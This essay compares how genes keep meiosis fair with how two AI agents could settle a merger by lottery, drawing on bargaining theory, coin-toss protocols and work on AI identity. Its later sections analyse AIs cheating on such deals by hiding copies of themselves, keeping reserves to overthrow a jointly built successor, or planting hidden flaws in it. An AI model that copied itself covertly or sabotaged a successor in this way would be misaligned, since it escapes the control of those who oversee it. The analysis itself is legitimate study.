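The k × W argument does not need a common unit. If the pool of resources is W and an agent values it in direct proportion to its size, a 30 percent chance of winning it is worth 0.3 × W in whatever unit that agent uses. Changing the unit multiplies this value by a positive number, which leaves the agent's ranking of pools unchanged. Two agents can therefore both prefer a larger pool even if no one can compare how strongly they prefer it.

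A lottery also avoids the problem if each agent only has to accept or refuse it and the successor pursues only the winner's goal. If the staple AI has a 40 percent chance of winning a war, it compares that with its chance of success under the lottery. It doesn't need to know what paperclips are worth to its rival, and the successor never has to weigh paperclips against staples.

The problem returns if we ask whether the lottery is the best arrangement for both agents taken together. Suppose the paperclip AI values a universe of paperclips at 10 and a universe of staples at 9, while the staple AI values staples at 10 and paperclips at 0. The values sum to 19 for staples and 10 for paperclips, so giving the universe to the staple AI looks clearly better than tossing a coin. But if we multiply all the paperclip AI's numbers by 100, its preferences stay the same and the sums become 910 for staples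 and 1,000 for paperclips. Without a common unit for the two agents' values, there is no correct answer to which total is larger.

A fair coin gives each side the same chance however much it has at stake, so the paperclip AI gets an even chance of a victory it hardly needs. The two AIs could do better by bargaining, again without a common unit. The paperclip AI would give up the coin toss and agree to staples in return for a modest concession, which the staple AI would have good reason to offer.

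The agents can choose the odds of a lottery without comparing their utilities. Under a rule devised by the mathematician John Nash, they work out how much each side would gain compared with having no agreement, multiply the two gains, and choose the agreement with the largest product. Doubling one side's utilities doubles the product for every possible agreement, so the choice stays the same. If the successor is certain to succeed and a war would give each AI a 40 percent chance of success, the rule selects even odds. If a war would instead give the staple AI a 40 percent chance and the paperclip AI only 20 percent, it selects odds of 60 to 40 in favour of staples. The rule selects even odds only if the agents would do equally well without an agreement.

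## What keeps meiosis fair, and where it fails

Two AI agents bargaining over the odds of a lottery would settle on even odds only if they were about equally strong. The two alleles at a locus usually have even odds of being passed on, regardless of their effects on the body, although neither benefits from even odds as such. Other genes do benefit, and they usually keep the odds even.

### Who gains from even odds

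In Okasha's example of a driver, an aa body leaves 10 successful gametes, an AA body leaves 8, and an Aa body leaves 9, of which six carry A and three carry a. A copy of A therefore leaves one more gamete than a copy of a would with the same partner. With random mating, A would go from one copy in a thousand to 999 in a thousand in about 60 generations, while the average body's output fell from ten gametes to eight. Okasha's figure of 45 percent for a stable mixture seems to come from crediting each copy in an AA or aa body with the body's whole output instead of half. That puts the balance point at 4/9, but the mixture still wouldn't be stable, because A would die out if it started below that point and take over if it started above it.

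The rival allele a would gain from driving just as A does, so if only these two alleles affected the odds, nothing would keep them at one half. Genes at unlinked loci share the damage from driving but not the gain, and they lose a fifth of their copies when the number of gametes falls from ten to eight.

Leigh called these bystanders a "parliament of genes". In a species with many chromosomes, nearly all genes are unlinked to any given driver, and the driver harms all of them. Ilan Eshel generalised the argument in 1985. According to *Mendel's First Law* (Veller 2022), he showed that selection always favours an unlinked gene that moves the odds back towards even, but can favour a linked gene that pushes them further away. The geneticist James Crow thought the parliament was "mainly responsible for keeping the Mendelian system honest".

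A gene that suppresses drive gains because fewer of the gametes that carry it also carry the driving allele, A. In Okasha's example the damage comes from carrying A, so an Aa body leaves nine gametes with or without drive, and an unlinked suppressor gets into half of them either way. With drive, two-thirds of the suppressor's gametes also carry A, and without drive only half do. While A is rare, nearly all the gametes with A grow into Aa bodies, which leave nine gametes, and nearly all those without it grow into aa bodies, which leave ten. The bodies that inherit the suppressor therefore leave 9.5 gametes on average without drive, instead of 9.33.

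That is a gain of less than two percent, and only the copies in Aa bodies get it. Suppression also has to come before every body is AA. After that, every gamete carries A whatever the odds, so a suppressor has no effect and the bodies still leave eight gametes.

### Policing by close neighbours

Most genes, the "parliament", are not close to the driver, and selection on each of them to suppress it is weak. Selection can be much stronger on the few genes close to the driver. Veller asked which of these two groups suppressors usually come from.

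In Veller's model, a driver D gets into a share (1 + δ)/2 of the gametes of a body that also carries its rival d, where δ is the strength of the drive. D lowers output only in bodies with two copies of it, by a fraction s. As D becomes more common, it is paired with another D more often and does more damage, so D and d settle into a stable mixture, with D at a frequency of p = δ/s. If δ is 0.05 and s is 0.1, D gets into 52.5 percent of the gametes of a Dd body and makes up half of all copies at its locus.

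A single suppressor, M, then appears by mutation somewhere in the genome. It restores even odds and does not itself reduce fitness. Most new mutations, even useful ones, disappear by chance within a few generations, so Veller calculated how likely M was to become established.

Suppose first that M arises right beside the driver's locus. Half the time it lands on a chromosome with D, where it cancels the drive of the allele it travels with. The pair then has D's harm without D's advantage, and it almost certainly dies out. The other half of the time M lands beside d. In the stable mixture, d's better health exactly makes up for the gametes it loses to drive. With M beside it, d keeps the better health and stops losing gametes, which gives the pair an advantage of p²s, or 2.5 percent. A new mutation with a small advantage establishes itself with a probability of about twice that advantage,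 here 5 percent. The average over the two cases is

½ × 0 + ½ × 0.05 = 0.025.

If M arises on a different chromosome from the driver, it gains only through its association with other genes, as in Okasha's example. Its advantage is about 2p²(1 − p)δs, or an eighth of a percent, and its probability of becoming established is 0.0025. A suppressor next to the driver is ten times as likely to become established.

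The ratio between the two probabilities is 2δ, so it depends on the strength of the drive and not on how much harm the driver does. Harm strengthens selection on near and distant suppressors alike, so it cancels out. Veller found this surprising because biologists had expected the rest of the genome to suppress the most harmful drivers most strongly.

The number of other chromosomes can make up for weak selection. If there were no crossing over and all chromosomes were the same length, an unlinked suppressor would be the more likely one once the number of different chromosomes exceeded 1 + 1/(2δ).

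| Strength of drive (δ) | Driver's share of gametes | Unlinked suppressor's chance, relative to one beside the driver | Chromosomes above which unlinked suppression is likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 52.5% | 0.1 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.2 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1 | 2 |

Crossing over lowers these thresholds because it makes genes elsewhere on the driver's own chromosome less tightly linked to d. By Veller's approximation, a suppressor that crossing over separates from the driver one time in ten has a 0.0125 probability of becoming established, half the probability for a suppressor right beside the driver. Veller concluded that, for suppressors without costs, a few chromosomes are usually enough for the parliament of genes to prevail, though weak drive can require many.

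A suppressor that lowered its bearer's output by half a percent could still spread from a place beside d, the allele the driver acts against, but not from another chromosome, where the reduction would be four times its whole advantage. So when suppression lowers output, or when drive is weak and chromosomes are few, suppression tends to come from genes close to d.

So fair meiosis can sometimes be enforced without a disinterested majority, which is mildly encouraging for a lottery between two AIs with no bystanders. But enforcement still always requires some gene that can spread by stopping the cheat.

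### Shuffling as a defence

Crossing over can also make cheating harder in general, without a separate suppressor for each driver. Most known drivers need at least two genes that are inherited together, and crossing over can separate them.

Segregation Distorter, on the second chromosome of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, is the classic example. Its main gene is a shortened extra copy of a normal gene, and it kills sperm that carry many copies of a repeated stretch of DNA called Responder. *Disruption of small RNAs and mechanistic variation in Segregation Distorter* (Edvalson, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a chromosome with fewer than 100 copies is immune and one with roughly 300 or more is sensitive. The main gene therefore benefits only if it is inherited with a short, immune Responder.

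Suppose that a male fly has the killer and an immune Responder on one chromosome, and a sensitive Responder without the killer on the other. Let r be the chance that crossing over separates the two loci. If every sperm with a sensitive Responder dies, the killer's share of the survivors is

1 − r.

If there is no crossing over between the killer and its target locus, all the surviving sperm carry the killer. If the loci are unlinked, r is one half, and half of the survivors carry the killer, the same share as under fair meiosis. But the fly has lost half its sperm, including many that carried the killer. Any resulting loss of fertility therefore harms the killer, with no increase in its share of the surviving sperm to offset the harm.

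David Haig and Alan Grafen proposed in 1991 that this is one reason genomes shuffle. Selection would favour genes on other chromosomes that raised the rate of crossing over, because they would break up such partnerships.

Ridley's *Mendel's Demon* locates Rawls's veil of ignorance in crossing over, which makes a gene's companions in one generation a poor guide to its companions in the next, so groups of genes that cheat together can't last. Okasha accepts the biology but disputes the analogy. Harsanyi's observer doesn't know who she will be, whereas shuffling makes only a gene's future companions uncertain. In Okasha's view, genes have a common interest because the two alleles at each locus have an equal chance of being passed on, and shuffling helps protect that equality.

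He allows one exception. A gene might cause the gamete it is in to kill the sister gamete that formed alongside it. Crossing over makes it uncertain whether the sister carries the same gene, so such a gene would be as likely to destroy its own copy as a rival's. In this case the uncertainty does concern the gene's own place. Okasha has the stronger argument about Harsanyi, but Ridley's point is more useful for designing a lottery, because it concerns how to stop participants from rigging the draw.

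Drivers have evolved a way round this defence using inversions, which are stretches of chromosome that run in the opposite direction from normal. An inversion largely prevents crossing over with a normal partner. Most Segregation Distorter chromosomes have acquired inversions that keep the killer gene together with other genes that strengthen it.

*Selfing Promotes Spread and Introgression of Segregation Distorters in Hermaphroditic Plants* (2024) found in a model that self-fertilisation helps some pollen killers to spread. Biologists, however, have generally regarded inbreeding as a defence against drivers, since drive needs two different alleles in one body and inbreeding makes such bodies rarer. Self-fertilisation can help a killer partly because it reduces the effective rate of recombination between the killer and its antidote, which recombination can separate only in plants that also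 carry alternative alleles.

### One way out of the body

Even odds at each locus would not make a body's genes cooperate if they left the body by different routes. Richard Dawkins argued in *The Selfish Gene* that genes cooperate because they all reach the next generation through the same eggs or sperm. A cold virus in the same body spreads through sneezes, so it can do well even if its host has no children.

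Mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, have a few genes of their own. In most plants and animals, offspring inherit these genes only from the mother. This creates a conflict in plants that make both seeds and pollen.

Suppose a plant bears 10 seeds and its pollen fathers 10 more on other plants. A gene copy on a chromosome in the cell's nucleus gets into half of each group, or 10 seeds in all. A mitochondrial gene gets into all 10 seeds the plant bears and none of those it fathers. Now suppose a mutation stops the plant from making pollen, and the plant uses the materials it saves to bear 12 seeds instead of 10.

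| | Plant with pollen | Plant without pollen |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds borne | 10 | 12 |
| Seeds fathered | 10 | 0 |
| Seeds that inherit a given nuclear gene copy | 10 | 6 |
| Seeds that inherit a given mitochondrial gene | 10 | 12 |

A mitochondrial gene with this effect spreads, even though it leaves each nuclear gene copy with 40 percent fewer descendants. A nuclear gene would gain by abolishing pollen only if the plant then bore more than twice as many seeds. Botanists know of mitochondrial genes that cause male sterility in many flowering plants, including maize, and of nuclear genes, called restorers, that bring the pollen back.

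Meiosis can be perfectly fair throughout this conflict, with even odds between nuclear alleles. The conflict comes from a gene that is passed on through only half of the plant's reproduction.

Bacteria that live inside cells can have the same one-sided interest. Insects and their relatives often carry *Wolbachia*, which passes from mothers to offspring. *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements* (Larracuente, Gould and Dyer, 2026) describes one *Wolbachia* strategy, which makes embryos fail when infected males mate with incompatible females. Males don't pass the bacteria on, so the bacteria inside a male lose nothing when his offspring die. When the mothers are uninfected, these deaths leave more room for the offspring of infected mothers.

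Sex chromosomes are an intermediate case. A male passes his X chromosome only to daughters and his Y only to sons. An X that destroys sperm carrying a Y doubles its share of the surviving sperm. Several of the best-known drivers work this way.

### How even the odds are in human sperm

*A method for low-coverage single-gamete sequence analysis* (Carioscia, Weaver and colleagues, 2022) reports the most exact test of fair meiosis in people. The team analysed published DNA data from 41,189 sperm from 25 men, with between 969 and 3,377 sperm from each. The sequencing had covered only about one percent of the DNA in each cell, so the team compared sperm from the same man to reconstruct the two versions of each of his chromosomes. They could then work out which version each sperm carried at almost every point along each chromosome, and count how many sperm carried each version.

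No allele in any of the men departed significantly from even odds after the team corrected for the number of places tested. The largest imbalance was near one end of chromosome 2, where 56 percent of one man's sperm carried the same version. On average, two sperm from the same man matched at 49.9996 percent of the places where his two copies differed, compared with the 50 percent expected if meiosis is fair. An earlier study of families had found that siblings share slightly more than expected, 50.43 percent, but the sperm showed no such excess.

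For a man with the average number of sperm in the study, the study had a 91 percent chance of detecting an allele that got into 58 percent of them, but only a 68 percent chance if the allele got into 57 percent. It would almost certainly have missed the driver in Veller's example, which gets into 52.5 percent. Twenty-five men also carry only a small sample of the rare alleles in the human population, and the team had to leave out highly repetitive DNA, which contains drivers in other species.

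The method also samples only sperm, and it includes them all regardless of how well they swim. If a driver made sperm without it swim badly, both kinds would still be equally common in the sample, and the bias would appear only at fertilisation. Eggs may offer more scope for bias than sperm do. Female meiosis makes one egg and discards the other products, so an allele can gain by being on the side of the dividing cell that becomes the egg.

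Baldwin-Brown, Wesolowski and colleagues (2026), in *Signatures of sex ratio distortion in humans*, searched for drivers without using DNA. They used the recorded sexes of 76,445 people in Utah family trees, some going back to the 1700s, to look for male lines with too many sons. In the one line that stood out, 33 men with the same Y chromosome had 89 children over seven generations, and 60 of the children were boys.

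A Y chromosome that gets into two-thirds of successful sperm would explain this. Harmful mutations wouldn't, because on either sex chromosome they tend to reduce the number of sons. But the researchers picked this family out of a very large collection because it was extreme. When they randomly reassigned the sexes 1,000 times, the probability of an equally striking family ranged from 0.1 to 5 percent, depending on how they measured the bias. Without sperm or DNA from the family, the case remains suggestive. Larracuente and colleagues call the question open, drawing on a 2026 review that found most reports of distortion in humans preliminary or conflicting.

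### Drivers that get through

Other species provide clear cases of unfair inheritance. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. The *t* haplotype of house mice is a block of linked genes that impairs the swimming of sperm that lack it, and Ab10, a form of maize chromosome 10, reaches the egg by moving ahead of its counterpart when the cell divides. *Ancient gene drives* (Price, Verspoor and Wedell, 2019) discusses SR, an X chromosome in the fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* that kills all sperm carrying a Y. *Large-Scale Selective Sweep among Segregation Distorter Chromosomes in African Populations* (Presgraves, Gérard and colleagues, 2009) reports both how often males pass on Segregation Distorter and how common it is in the wild.

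| Driver | Species | Share of offspring that inherit it from a parent with one copy | How common it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segregation Distorter | Fruit fly | Nearly all, from fathers | 1–5% in most populations |
| *t* haplotype | House mouse | 90–100%, from fathers | Up to about 30% of mice |
| Ab10 | Maize | About 70–83%, from mothers | About 6% of maize lines |
| SR | *D. pseudoobscura* | All, from fathers | Up to about 30% |

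With such odds, all four should have spread throughout their species long ago if nothing held them back. One reason they haven't is that they harm organisms that carry two copies, as in Veller's model. Mice with two copies of the *t* haplotype die or are sterile, depending on the version, and maize plants with two copies of Ab10 produce fewer seeds and poorer pollen.

For Segregation Distorter, suppressors matter too. When Edvalson and colleagues deleted the main killer gene from a driving chromosome, the chromosome's share of offspring fell from nearly all to 54 percent. The rest of the fly's genome can't delete the gene, but it may be protected if the target chromosome loses copies of Responder or if genes elsewhere, called unlinked suppressors, interfere with the killing. Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025), in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*,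 looked for both defences in 90 fly strains. Unlinked suppressors were widespread, and Larracuente and colleagues describe them as a major force limiting the driver's spread.

This fits Veller's model quite well. Segregation Distorter drives almost perfectly, but only in males, so its average δ over the two sexes is about one half. At that strength, a suppressor on another chromosome is about as likely to succeed as one beside the driver, and the fly has three other pairs of chromosomes where one could arise. Here the parliament of genes seems to work much as Leigh described it.

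In another fruit fly, *Drosophila simulans*, a gene on the X chromosome called *Dox* can disrupt sperm that carry a Y, so that more than 80 percent of a male's offspring are daughters. Biologists rarely see this because a modified copy of *Dox* on a different chromosome makes small RNA molecules that silence the original.

In fission yeast, genes called *wtf* drivers kill the spores, which are the yeast's gametes, that don't inherit them. *Veni, vidi, vici* (López Hernández and Zanders, 2018) explains how. Each driver makes a poison protein and an antidote protein from overlapping stretches of the same gene. The poison appears before the cell divides and enters all four spores. The antidote appears later and stays inside the spores that carry the gene, so the others die. Because a single gene makes both proteins, crossing over has no pair of genes to separate.

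*A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver* (Bravo Núñez, Lange and Zanders, 2018) reports that one of these genes, *wtf13*, gets into 97 percent of the surviving spores when the alternative allele gives no protection against its poison. It also describes a suppressor, *wtf18-2*, that arose by chance in laboratory yeast and makes only an antidote. When the two genes were alternatives at the same locus, every spore inherited one antidote or the other, so fertility returned to normal and each gene again had an even chance of being inherited.

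But *wtf18-2* protects only the spores that inherit it. Suppose that it sat on a different chromosome from *wtf13* and that the poison killed every unprotected spore. A quarter of the spores would inherit neither gene and die. Two-thirds of the survivors would carry the driver, and two-thirds would carry the suppressor. The driver would do worse than it would without the suppressor, but the suppressor would now have better than even odds itself, and only for as long as the driver kept killing spores. Selection favours genes that benefit from stopping a driver, and this produces even odds only when stopping the driver also restores them.

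### Cheating that leaves no trace

A count of known drivers probably understates how often alleles have biased their own transmission. Presgraves and colleagues argue in their 2026 review that biologists found the famous drivers largely because they had conspicuous side effects, such as broods of daughters. A driver leaves no such clue if it is weak, if a suppressor has silenced it, or if it has already taken over. In Okasha's example, once every organism is AA, a geneticist would find nothing wrong with meiosis at that locus, although the driver has permanently reduced the population's output by a fifth. Measurements like those of Carioscia and colleagues show how even the odds of transmission are now, but they can't show that the alleles now present spread through fair transmission.

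Veller relates that Graham Bell went further in 1982 and considered the possibility that most genomes are full of strong drivers. Meiosis would then look fair only because rival chromosomes carry evenly matched drivers.

Crosses between separate populations can reveal hidden drivers, because they can separate a driver from its suppressor or pair it with a chromosome that has no defence against it. Seymour, Chae and colleagues (2018), in *Transmission ratio distortion is frequent in Arabidopsis thaliana controlled crosses*, examined more than 500 sets of plants descended from such crosses in thale cress, a small weed. Up to a quarter of the sets had uneven inheritance, and most of those had it in only one region of the genome. Some of this may come from combinations of genes that work badly together and kill seeds or seedlings. But inheritance was even in most crosses, which is hard to reconcile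 with genomes full of strong drivers.

*Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. In its models, suppressors usually spread and nearly eliminate distortion, and the distorting gene then often disappears from the population. Some distorters have visible effects only in hybrids, which the paper takes as a sign that suppression is the normal state.

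Larracuente and colleagues report that *Stellate*, a gene in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, probably still drives in natural populations, based on genetic work published in 2026. Biologists had long regarded the gene as the relic of a driver that suppressors had disabled.

The hardest cases for the parliament are old drivers that nobody has seen suppressed. According to Price and colleagues, SR is more than a million years old. Researchers searched for suppressors in the 1940s, 1970s, 1980s and 2010s and found none. SR's frequency falls from about 30 percent near the Mexican border to zero in Canada, a pattern that has hardly changed in 80 years. Price and colleagues also say the *t* haplotype shows no evidence of suppression.

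Lack of opportunity is a poor explanation. The fly is abundant and breeds several times a year, and a subspecies in Colombia has completely suppressed a different, younger driver. In *Drosophila simulans*, an X-linked driver called *Paris* spread from southeast Africa within about two decades, and suppressors followed only years later.

Price and colleagues suggest that SR may have become too complicated to stop. Its inversions lock together more than 2,100 genes. If each new suppressor led to the spread of a new enhancer inside the inversions, a mutation that blocked any single part of the mechanism might no longer stop SR.

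Crosses between the two subspecies provide some support for this history. *Consequences of drive on the evolution of genomes and species* (Edvalson and Larracuente, 2025) discusses an experiment that moved SR from American flies into an otherwise Colombian genome. The resulting males were mostly sterile, while males with an ordinary American X were fertile. One possibility is that SR kills all the sperm in these males, including those that carry it, because Colombian flies lack a suppressor that American flies evolved earlier. If so, American flies once evolved a defence against SR, but SR has since changed in a way that they haven't yet countered.

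## Would AI agents share a fate that makes cheating costly?

An allele left out of a gamete can't reverse that result and can be passed on only through the body's other gametes. Killer genes such as *wtf13* come closest to overturning a draw, because they destroy spores that inherited the rival allele, but they still don't get into those spores. An AI agent that lost a merger lottery might have better options, including going to war, which the lottery was meant to prevent.

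### A ten-sided die and an army

Dai worked through this problem using an example discussed under *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. Two countries could roll a ten-sided die instead of going to war. Country A has a 90 percent chance of taking over country B either way, and each side saves a trillion dollars if both respect the roll.

But A's army is as strong after the roll as before it. If nothing stops A from attacking when it loses, its overall chance of conquering B is

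0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

To see what this does to the bargain, suppose that each country values control of B at 100 trillion dollars.

| | A's chance of taking B | Average result for A (trillions) | Average result for B (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| War at once | 90% | 89 | 9 |
| A roll that both respect | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| A roll that A ignores if it loses | 99% | 98.9 | 0.9 |

B would rather fight at once than accept a roll that A might ignore. With these war costs, that holds whenever B values its independence at more than 10 trillion dollars. B could also refuse to surrender after losing, but then the war would happen whatever the die showed. B could instead surrender without a roll in return for a payment worth its one-in-ten chance, but A could take the payment back as soon as it controlled B.

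Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, calls this a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer some bargain to a war, but at least one would have a reason to break it. Fearon's puzzle was that war wastes resources, so rational states should be able to find something better. If two players can divide $100, or pay $20 each to fight for all of it at even odds, each expects $30 from fighting, and both gain from any division that gives each more than $30. Fearon doubted that many wars happen because the prize, such as a throne, seems impossible to divide, since rivals can take turns or draw lots. Mafia dons have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

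Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, took the point about lots further. If two states fight over an indivisible territory worth 1, state A wins with probability p, and the fighting destroys a fraction d of the territory's value. A therefore expects p × (1 − d) from war, and B expects (1 − p) × (1 − d). A lottery with the same odds gives them expected values of p and 1 − p, which is better for both if fighting destroys anything. Powell concluded that indivisibility never explains a war by itself, and that the problem is that the states can't bind themselves to the lottery. Binding arbitration has the same weakness, since it saves the parties money only if the loser can't go to court afterwards.

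Dai's paperclip and staple AIs have a dispute of this kind, since half a universe is useless to either. If they agree on how a war would go, then by Powell's argument some lottery is better for both than war. The remaining difficulty is getting the loser to accept the result.

### Punishing software that can copy itself

A commenter in the same online discussion thought that AIs might find it harder than humans to keep agreements. People have bodies, which make it hard to hide from a government or act anonymously, so a person who breaks a promise risks punishment. A program that could copy itself to computers anywhere in the world might escape punishment. The commenter also expected AIs to differ more than people do in their goals and ways of thinking, which would make them harder to predict.

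Bodies help restrain cheating by people and by alleles, but for different reasons. The police can find and arrest a thief because the thief has a body, even if the thief doesn't care whether the victim prospers. An allele can reach the next generation only through the body that carries it, so it loses copies if that body fails. Software that copies itself freely could lack both restraints, since it might have no fixed location and no need for the other party to succeed.

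Beren Millidge (2025) was more hopeful about cooperation in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego. Humans have to judge a liar by words and facial expressions, but AIs might be able to read one another's source code and internal states, and might remember a betrayal indefinitely. Millidge thought this could make deception nearly impossible. But reading a rival's code and internal states does not protect against a copy that nobody knows about, unless they include a record of the copying.

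### Handing over everything

In Dai's proposal, the two AIs jointly build a successor. Once it holds everything they owned, the loser has nothing left to fight with, so the proposal doesn't depend on catching cheats. The equivalent for the two countries would be to give both armies to a neutral force before rolling the die.

This makes the loser harmless, but if the draw comes first, the loser gains no stake in the successor's work, so it keeps the bargain only because it is too weak to break it.

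Everything then depends on whether the AIs really transfer all they have. The staple AI might hide some money, some weapons or a copy of itself. If paperclips win the toss, this reserve tries to overthrow the successor, and succeeds with probability h. With a fair coin and a successor that is otherwise certain to succeed, the paperclip AI's chance of getting its way is

½ × (1 − h).

If the paperclip AI would have a 40 percent chance of winning a war, it still gains from the lottery as long as h is below one-fifth. So the AIs can tolerate some cheating, as long as a loser who cheats has little chance against a successor that holds nearly everything both sides owned.

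A hidden copy is more dangerous than hidden money because it can keep working. Even if it could do nothing on the day of the draw, it might spend years gathering resources. Searching the staple AI's own computers wouldn't find a copy on a stranger's server, so the paperclip AI has to guess h without knowing what its rival has hidden. One participant in an online discussion of mergers said that, in their business experience, almost every deal included some cheating and the method was new every time.

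The AIs also have to verify the successor. Dai suggested checking it during construction, which could work for a program with a written goal, but both AIs may be unable to read the goal of a neural network. An AI that understood the design better than its rival could also build in a flaw that stayed hidden until after the transfer, even if the rival watched every step.

The transfer is also risky. In one forum proposal, the AIs build the successor in a place they both monitor, gradually move their resources to it and then shut down. A critic replied that each AI would gain by letting the other shut down first. Moving the resources gradually reduces this problem, because neither AI has much left to fight with by the time they are due to shut down.

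Powell's analysis of shifting power suggests how small the steps need to be. A state that expects to become weaker may attack while it is still strong. If war destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, and the state's chance of victory is about to fall by an amount D, a very patient state prefers to fight now if

D × (1 − d) > d.

If a war would destroy a tenth of the prize, the limit is a fall of about 11 percentage points. Two AIs could keep each shift well below that by taking turns handing over small, matching amounts. A hidden reserve would make this calculation unreliable, because neither side would know how much power had really moved.

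### When only two are left

Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes spread over 23 pairs of chromosomes, so nearly all of them are uninvolved when alleles at any one locus compete. Those uninvolved genes are one source of suppressors, which counter alleles that cheat, but a merger of two AIs has no uninvolved parties.

Dai noticed a version of this problem in 2008. If minds couldn't merge but could rewrite themselves, a group of them might all adopt the same combined goal, with a trusted third party verifying the changes. Groups could then combine too, but each combination would leave fewer outsiders to serve as the third party. Dai asked who would do it when only two groups remained, and thought the process might stop there, just short of a single agent.

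Adding more AIs wouldn't necessarily keep a lottery fair the way unlinked genes help keep meiosis fair. When a meiotic driver harms the body, unlinked alleles lose copies, and the driver can't compensate them for the loss. But an AI whose goal is to make thumbtacks may not care whether paperclips or staples win, and a cheating AI could offer it a share of the universe in return for not intervening.

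Millidge lists roughly equal power among the conditions for cooperation, because it allows coalitions to restrain a defector. Millidge also points out that being stronger than any single rival is very different from being stronger than all of them combined. An AI with 30 percent of all resources could probably beat any one of seven rivals with 10 percent each, but not all seven together. The seven would have to coordinate, though, and each might prefer to leave the fighting to the others. A suppressor gene doesn't need a coalition, since it can spread whenever stopping the driver benefits its own copies.

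### Tossing a coin by telephone

The same difference between two parties and many also affects the draw. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Manuel Blum described how two people who don't trust each other can toss a coin by telephone. Alice chooses 0 or 1 and sends Bob her choice in a locked form, which he can't read and she can't change. Bob then announces his 0 or 1, and Alice sends the key. Bob wins if the numbers match, and otherwise Alice does. Neither can steer the result, because each has to choose without knowing the other's number.

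But Alice learns the result before Bob does. If she has lost, she can hang up without sending the key. If Bob then tosses a coin of his own to settle the matter, Alice gets a second chance, and wins with a probability of

½ + ½ × ½ = ¾.

Country A got its extra chance in much the same way, by attacking when it lost the roll.

Researchers had already designed protocols that let a network of computers toss a coin together, agreeing on a random bit with negligible bias, given a standard assumption about encryption and as long as fewer than half of the computers were faulty. Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that no protocol can fully solve the problem when half are faulty. This limit applies to a merger of two AIs, where a single cheat is half of the participants. With three AIs, the other two are a majority and can finish the toss without the cheat.

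According to *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority*, by Beimel, Omri and Orlov, if at least half the parties may be malicious, they can bias the result of any r-round protocol by at least some fixed multiple of 1/r. The reason is easiest to see with two parties. At every stage, each needs a provisional result to use if the other quits. Before they exchange any messages, their provisional results match half the time, and at the end they always match. If each round has one message in each direction, the rate of agreement rises from 50 to 100 percent over 2r messages, so at least one message must raise it by 1/(4r) or more. A party that quits at that point whenever its provisional result is bad can bias the other's result by an amount on the order of 1/r.

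More rounds make the toss fairer. According to Beimel and colleagues, for more than two decades the best known protocols had a bias of about t/√r, where t is the number of cheats and r is the number of rounds. Later protocols for two parties came close to Cleve's limit. Ignoring constant factors, 10,000 rounds would leave a bias of about 1 percent with the older methods and about 0.01 percent with the newer ones. Either bias would matter little to two AIs choosing between a coin toss and a ruinous war.

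They could also agree that whoever hangs up loses, so Alice can't gain by hanging up. Cleve's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it requires Bob's result to stay fair whichever way Alice wants to tilt it, and here everyone knows that the staple AI wants staples. Instead of exchanging messages, the AIs could also watch a random physical event together, such as a radioactive decay in equipment that both have inspected. Two AIs could therefore probably get a fair draw without help. But the rule against hanging up works only if something makes the quitter accept her loss, and a fair draw doesn't stop the loser from attacking.

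### What would count as an AI's body?

To tell whether two AIs share a fate, we need to know where one ends and the other begins. Jan Kulveit argues in *The Pando Problem* (2025) that AI systems are often more like plants than people in this respect. Pando is a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks in Utah, all growing from one root system. Cutting down one trunk doesn't fell the others, so each is an individual in one sense, but the whole grove is a single organism in another.

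An individual AI could likewise be one conversation, every conversation that runs on the same weights (the numbers a neural network acquires in training), or even a family of models that keeps its name and character through successive updates. Kulveit points out that game theory's predictions depend on who the players are, and suggests trying to fence against yourself with a toothpick in each hand. It is hard to make this a real fight, because each hand's controller knows too much about the other's plans.

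Two rival agents running on the same weights might not act as rivals, and they might disagree about what they stood to lose. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes work by Douglas and colleagues that distinguishes six possible boundaries for an AI's self: its weights, a single instance, a collective, a lineage, a character, or a whole system with its tools. According to *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), Douglas and colleagues found that the choice of boundary can affect how models behave and what they report about themselves. An agent that identified with a single conversation might treat the end of that conversation as a serious loss, while one that identified with its weights might not.

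To compare candidates for a merger lottery, it helps to ask what an enforcer could do to each and how a cheat could avoid it.

| Candidate for the body | What an enforcer could do | How a cheat could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Delete or retrain them | Keep another copy elsewhere |
| Running instance | End it | Start another with the same goal |
| Hardware | Switch it off or seize it | Move to other computers |
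| Operator's account | Freeze its money and tools | Use another account or an accomplice |

Hardware is the closest thing AI agents have to an animal's body, because it has a location and two agents could depend on the same machines. But they would share a fate only if neither could move to other machines.

An AI might cheat even if enforcers had a perfect way of destroying it. The staple AI may value its own survival only as a means of making staples. If enforcers deleted it while a copy or a like-minded partner carried on making staples, it would have lost little by its own standard. It would share a fate with the paperclip AI only if it had no way to get staples made outside the merger.

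Alleles have copies outside the body too, in other members of the species. Those copies can't change which gametes the body makes, but a copy of the staple AI outside the merger could attack the successor.

### What designers could supply instead

People who deploy AI agents can decide what the agents depend on. For example, they could give two agents a single account and no other way to pay for computing power or tools. An agent that ruined the account would then ruin its own prospects. Each agent would still gain by taking more than its share, so the designers would also have to fix the shares, as meiosis does. An agent that found outside funding would no longer depend on the shared account.

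Another option is to make each agent pay a deposit that it loses if it ignores the draw. In a dispute over a $1,000 contract, an agent that lost the draw might have a 20 percent chance of getting the contract anyway by cheating. A deposit of a little over $200 would exceed its expected gain. But country A could expect 89 trillion dollars from attacking after it lost the roll, so its deposit would have to exceed that amount, which is almost as much as the prize. Deposits therefore suit agents that own much more than they are fighting over, which rules out Dai's two AIs because they are fighting over everything. Someone also has to hold the deposit. One legal proposal would give AI systems a form of personhood so that courts had an identifiable party to sanction, without first deciding whether the systems are conscious.

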